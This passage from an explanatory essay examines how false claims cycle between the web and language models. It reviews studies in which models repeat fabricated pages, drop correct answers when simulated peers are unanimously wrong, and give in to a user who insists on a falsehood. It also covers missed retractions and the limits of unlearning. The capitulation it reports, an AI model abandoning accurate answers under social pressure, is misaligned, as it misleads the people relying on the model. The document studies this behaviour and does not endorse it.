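
### Which loops have closed?

A loop involving a model closes only if a false claim enters the public record, a model picks it up from there and repeats it, and someone publishes the model's version, which later readers or models then use as support. The table shows which of these steps have been demonstrated in each case.

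| Case | Did a model repeat the claim? | Was the model's version published as fact? |
|---|---|---|
| StateGlobe's statistics | Not shown | Not shown |
| A BBC reporter's fictional article about his skill at eating hot dogs | Yes, ChatGPT and Google's AI, according to ProPublica | Not shown |
| The made-up engineering concept | Yes, most of the search tools tested | Not shown |
| Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals | Yes, Google's AI Overview | No, the reporters caught it |
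| The film from the style guide | Possibly | Yes, if a model copied it |
| The fake Williamson article | Yes, though models may have invented it anew each time | Yes, in many papers |
| "Vegetative electron microscopy" | Yes, in tests | Possibly, but authors may have copied or mistranslated it |

In the cases of the hot-dog article, the engineering concept and Brownsville, a model repeated a bad page, and the claim is not known to have spread further. The fake article and the microscopy phrase come closest to a closed loop, since both appeared in many papers. But there is no proof that a model took either one from the published record and that an author then printed the model's version.

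Loops in which a chatbot's false claim is published and then repeated by a chatbot are hard to prove, even if they are common. Someone investigating a Wikipedia loop can compare the article's edit history with the newspaper's publication date. But chatbot conversations are usually private, and authors rarely disclose which sentence or reference came from one. A model can also produce the same answer from its training data, from a web page or by inventing it again, and the published text may look identical in all three cases.

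## What corrects a wrong cascade

In theory, a single new public signal can break a wrong cascade, but somebody has to produce it and readers have to recognise it as new evidence. Using several local models and keeping human text in training both preserve variety, but neither corrects a particular false claim.

### Who has a reason to check

*False Cascades and the Cost of Truth* (Cheredina and Lukyanov, 2025) models people in a queue who each see a private signal about a claim and can then spend c to investigate it. An investigation finds proof with probability p if the claim is true and never finds proof if it is false. Being right is worth 1, and anyone who publishes proof settles the question for everyone and earns a reward V, such as recognition or a prize.

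Consider someone who gives the claim a probability x and is sure enough to endorse it even after a fruitless search. Searching can't change their choice, so all they can gain is the reward. They find proof with probability xp, so they investigate only if xpV is at least c, or

x ≥ c / (pV).

With p = 0.6, c = 0.3 and V = 0.6, they have to be at least 83 percent sure before they check. With V = 0.4, the cutoff is above 100 percent, so no such believer ever checks.

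Someone who thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false can also gain accuracy by investigating, and does so if ½p(1 + V) ≥ c. Cheredina and Lukyanov conclude that when this holds, any wrong cascade at the threshold where cascades begin can break. They treat truths that everyone rejects and falsehoods that everyone accepts as symmetric. That symmetry doesn't seem to follow from their assumptions, because an investigation can prove a true claim but can't disprove a false one.

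The difference is large in the first section's queue, with q = 0.7 and the own-signal rule. Suppose p = 0.6 and there is no reward.

- Everyone ahead of Carol rejects the claim, but her own signal favours it, so she gives it a probability of 0.30. Searching would raise her chance of being right from 70 to 88 percent.
- Everyone ahead of her accepts the claim, but her signal is against it, so she gives it 0.70. Searching would raise her chance of being right only from 70 to 72 percent, because any proof would support the choice she was about to make anyway.

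Carol therefore has nine times as much reason to check a claim that everyone rejects. If she checks an accepted falsehood, she finds nothing and rejects it, but the people behind her see only her rejection, not the search.

A falsehood is easier to correct if someone can prove a rival claim. A birth certificate with another date disproves the official's published date of birth, but no document shows that a made-up disease doesn't exist.

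A false consensus can also last because the investigator bears the whole cost, while everyone who comes later shares the benefit. Cheredina and Lukyanov calculate that a subsidy of c − ½p(1 + V) is just enough to make someone who sees the odds as even investigate. When costs and rewards vary, the people who check are those with the highest reward relative to their cost. For example, the official knows her own birthday, and Williamson knew at once that he hadn't written the article attributed to him.

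### Do models accept corrections as readily as errors?

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had four small models answer multiple-choice questions, then showed them the answers of six simulated peers and asked again. When the peers were split, the models abandoned 15.6 percent of their correct answers. When all six peers agreed on the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9 percent. When all six agreed on the correct answer, the share of wrong answers that the models fixed rose less, from 32.7 to 51.5 percent.

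Comparing against the split group exaggerates the difference. Three of the six peers in that group gave the right answer, and the other three each gave a different wrong one. A unanimously right group therefore had three more votes for the right answer than the split group did, while a unanimously wrong group had at least five more for its wrong answer.

In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) found the opposite pattern in 23 mostly larger models. They compared the answer each model gave alone with the answer it gave after scripted peers had unanimously contradicted it.

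| Questions | Right answers lost to wrong peers | Wrong answers fixed by correct peers |
|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues, seven sets | 63% | 52% |
| Hussain and Nielbo, broad knowledge | 23% | 60% |
| Hussain and Nielbo, hard science | 55% | 70% |
| Hussain and Nielbo, short factual questions | 71% | 94% |

Models are therefore not always easier to mislead than to correct. Neither study compares the two on the same questions, because a model can be misled only on questions it first answered correctly and corrected only on the rest. In the last row, which matters most for obscure facts, models accepted nearly every correction but also most errors, so a corrected model could easily be misled again.

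Unanimous peers can also lead models that began with different wrong answers to give the same one. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, models that started with a wrong answer ended with the peers' wrong answer 57 percent of the time.

Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, studied what happens after a model accepts a false correction. They chose questions that a model had answered correctly in two different wordings. A simulated user then insisted on a wrong answer until the model gave in. In 46 such cases, Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, later answered correctly 16 times when it could still see the whole conversation. When the researchers kept only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement, it answered correctly 42 times, so the model could still produce the fact, but the rest of the conversation had interfered.

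This effect may be specific to that model, since the Qwen and DeepSeek models in the same test showed no clear difference. Across 87 cases in six larger models, starting fresh gave 75 correct answers, and keeping the conversation gave 79.

In a follow-up with 115 cases, Dutta and colleagues tested how models responded to true and false claims. The models answered correctly 110 times after a true claim without evidence, and 114 times when evidence was added. They answered correctly 7 times after a false claim, and 33 times when the false claim came with true evidence contradicting it. These models seem to accept corrections readily without checking whether the evidence supports them.

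A model's attempt to correct a person can also fail. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that models often word their objections indirectly and mix them with agreement. In its study of 300 people, this ambiguity sometimes left misconceptions in place.

### Counting each source once

If readers could trace every page to the source of its evidence, they would stop giving copies extra weight. Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped doing so when a note told it that all the reports came from one wire story.

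Tracing only some of the copies may not be enough. In the earlier example of five copies against two independent reports, tracing every copy lowers the probability of the false claim to 0.30. If tracing misses one rewritten copy, the reader counts it as a second source and the probability is 0.50. If it misses two, the probability is 0.70 and the reader believes the claim. This is a serious weakness because the detector that Metales and colleagues built missed every model-written rewrite.

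Models don't always ignore repeated evidence, even when the repetition is visible in their input. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) added either repeated clinical findings or irrelevant text to medical cases. Neither contained new diagnostic information, but the model's next response differed between the two versions in 5.5 to 34.4 percent of comparisons. This is only indirect evidence of double counting, because a different response is not necessarily a more confident one.

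Tracing can also go too far, as when the instruction to count each source once made the strongest models discount independent reports.

### Labels on claims and on model-written text

A label can work well if it identifies the doubtful claim. Dutta and colleagues took 167 conversations in which a model had adopted a false answer. The model repeated the falsehood 70 times when the conversation kept the claim as an assertion, along with the model's own false answer, and 13 times when the claim appeared as an explicitly unverified quotation. The change affected Llama much more than Qwen. The labelled version also warned the model about the claim, which requires someone to know in advance which claim to doubt.

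Marking all model-written text would avoid that problem, but detectors miss some of that text. Suppose a third of English web pages contain model text, and a detector catches 72 percent of model text and flags 4.5 percent of human text, the rates Visokay and colleagues measured. About 89 percent of the pages it labels would contain model text, as would about 13 percent of the pages it leaves unlabeled.

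Labels on some pages may make people think the unlabelled ones are more accurate, an "implied truth" effect that Cheredina and Lukyanov warn about. Labels could still help developers filter a training corpus, although they don't show whether a text adds new evidence.

### Publishing doubts and reasons

Doubt helps later readers only if they can see it. In a second version of their model, Cheredina and Lukyanov let people state any opinion between 0 and 1, but people also want to stay close to the consensus. Each person states

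γ × (own belief) + (1 − γ) × (consensus),

where γ measures how much they care about accuracy. If the consensus is 0.70 and q = 0.7, a favourable signal raises someone's belief to 0.845 and a contrary one lowers it to 0.50. With γ = 0.1, they would state 0.71 or 0.68. A reader who sees the exact figures can work out the signal, but a reader who sees them rounded to one decimal place sees 0.7 in both cases. Asking writers to state a probability therefore does little good if summaries then round it off.

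Reasons make claims more persuasive whether or not the claims are true. When Hussain and Nielbo added a one-line reason to the peers' wrong answer, models gave up 24.9 percent of their correct answers on the broad-knowledge questions, up from 22.8 percent. When the peers claimed to be certain, the share fell to 18.6 percent. Earlier studies found that confident peers persuade models more, so the effect may depend on how peers express confidence.

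A single peer who gave the right answer helped much more. With one such peer, models gave up 15.3 percent of their correct answers on broad knowledge questions, and 55 percent instead of 71 percent on short factual ones. A dissenter who gave a different wrong answer made little difference. Publishing a minority view can therefore protect a correct answer, but disagreement alone doesn't seem to.

### Making models harder to sway

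Instructions to resist the crowd tend to make models resist corrections too. Hussain and Nielbo tested five such prompts, and every one that clearly helped models keep correct answers also made them less likely to adopt correct answers from peers. The strongest prompt asked models to reflect. On broad-knowledge questions, it raised the share of correct answers they kept by 7.9 percentage points but lowered the share of errors they fixed by 15.3 points.

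At those rates, reflection helps only if the model is right in about two-thirds of the disagreements where one side is right. On the short factual questions, the threshold is 44 percent, because reflection gained 10 points when the model was right and lost 8 when it was wrong. But the models answered only 9.4 percent of those questions correctly on their own, so they would often do better by adopting the other side's answer.

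Qu and colleagues also found that asking models to reconsider reduced the share of correct answers that models abandoned when their peers were unanimously wrong, from 63.9 to 41.2 percent. But it also reduced the share of errors that they fixed when their peers were unanimously right, from 52.7 to 33.4 percent, mostly because models went back to their first answer.

Dutta and colleagues tried a more drastic remedy. Whenever a model changed its answer, their program asked it the same question twice without the earlier conversation and accepted only an answer that matched both times. Persistent false answers fell from 2 to 0 out of 200. On a separate set of genuine corrections, correct answers fell from 163 to 0 out of 200, because leaving out the earlier conversation removed the correction along with the pressure.

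Step-by-step reasoning avoided the trade-off on questions that the models could work out. They kept their correct answers 7.2 percentage points more often and fixed their errors 9.6 points more often. Reasoning had no clear effect on subjects that depend on recall. Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking up facts would help there, but they didn't test this. A search would also have to find independent evidence, which is hard when every page has copied the same date.

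Another approach is to give more weight to sources with a good record. Job titles are a poor substitute for a good record. Qu and colleagues labelled some peers as team leaders or research directors, and models moved towards those peers' answers about as much when the answers were wrong as when they were right.

*Credibility Governance* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) simulated a system that gives more influence to agents whose past choices went on to gain credible support. When 70 of the 100 simulated agents started with the wrong belief, the group recovered faster than it did with equal votes or with votes weighted by money staked. But the system measures credibility by changes in support rather than by truth, so a coordinated group could earn credibility by promoting its own claim. The system penalises sudden surges of poorly supported opinion, though the paper acknowledges that manipulation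 could still defeat it.

### How retractions reach models

Models often miss retractions, which should be the public signal that ends a cascade. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers, all retracted early enough for the news to be in the training data. The models classified 82 to 88 percent of the papers as not retracted. Their explanations often cited the lack of any sign of a retraction in the text, which suggests that they had relied on the abstract alone.

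When the models saw only titles and abstracts, they wrongly called sound papers retracted in just 28 of about 49,000 answers. But retractions are also rare, and if journals had retracted one paper in a thousand, about four in five of the models' claims of retraction would be false at these rates.

A search tool can check whether a paper has been retracted, but it doesn't always do so. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues asked nine free tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026). ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight papers. Three tools made for researchers didn't answer all five correctly for any paper, possibly because their databases don't regularly add new retractions. The tests ran from June to September 2025, so current tools may do better.

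*AI misuse of retracted literature* tested three chatbots with 93 questions about retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT based 74 answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53 on them, and DeepSeek only one. DeepSeek may have detected the retractions or may have failed to find the papers, so its low count doesn't show that it can identify retracted work.

People are slow to pass on retractions too. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) found a median delay of 3.68 years before editors corrected a citation to a retracted paper. Editors made corrections sooner when a bot flagged the citation, but took longer when other researchers had cited the paper often, so the errors with the most apparent support tended to stay longest.

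An invented disease called bixonimania shows how uneven correction can be. In early 2024, Osmanovic Thunström's team described it in two blog posts and two preprints. The preprints' lead author had a made-up name that means "lying loser". According to Futurism, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity all treated the disease as real, while ChatGPT described it as probably made up, then as real a few days later. A journal retracted a paper that cited the fictional research after *Nature* asked about the paper, and Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* reports that the preprint server removed both preprints. In this case, the disease's inventor could prove that it was fake, and a journalist had a reason to follow up.

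Removing a page doesn't always keep it offline. Retraction Watch's *Withdrawn AI-written preprint on millipedes resurfaces, causing alarm* (2023) describes an AI-written paper that cited nonexistent work. A preprint server withdrew the paper in 2023, but it later resurfaced.

Deleted pages can also survive in training data. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Skrenta (2025), who directs Common Crawl, explains that it can't edit published archive files without breaking their integrity. When a publisher asks it to remove a page, Common Crawl leaves the page out of later crawls and hides it from its public search tools. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* describes an investigation that found no content file with a modification date after 2016. These disputes concerned copyright, but the same limits apply to a page withdrawn because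 it was false. A developer who trains on an older archive can still pick up that page, even though a search of the index no longer finds it.

Developers can also try to remove a claim from a trained model, which researchers call unlearning. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested this on 141 claims from retracted papers. They wrote two sets of questions about the same claims and trained models to forget the answers to one set. With one method, the OLMo model's accuracy fell from 88 to 45 percent on that set, but only from 85 to 78 percent on the other. The model had mostly lost the answers to particular questions and kept the claims.

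Another unlearning method removed more from a Llama model, lowering its accuracy from 85 to 33 percent on the first set and from 76 to 13 percent on the second. But the model's score on a general knowledge test also fell, from 65 to 51 percent. Even successful unlearning wouldn't teach a model that a journal had retracted the claim, so the model could relearn the claim from the next page that repeats it.
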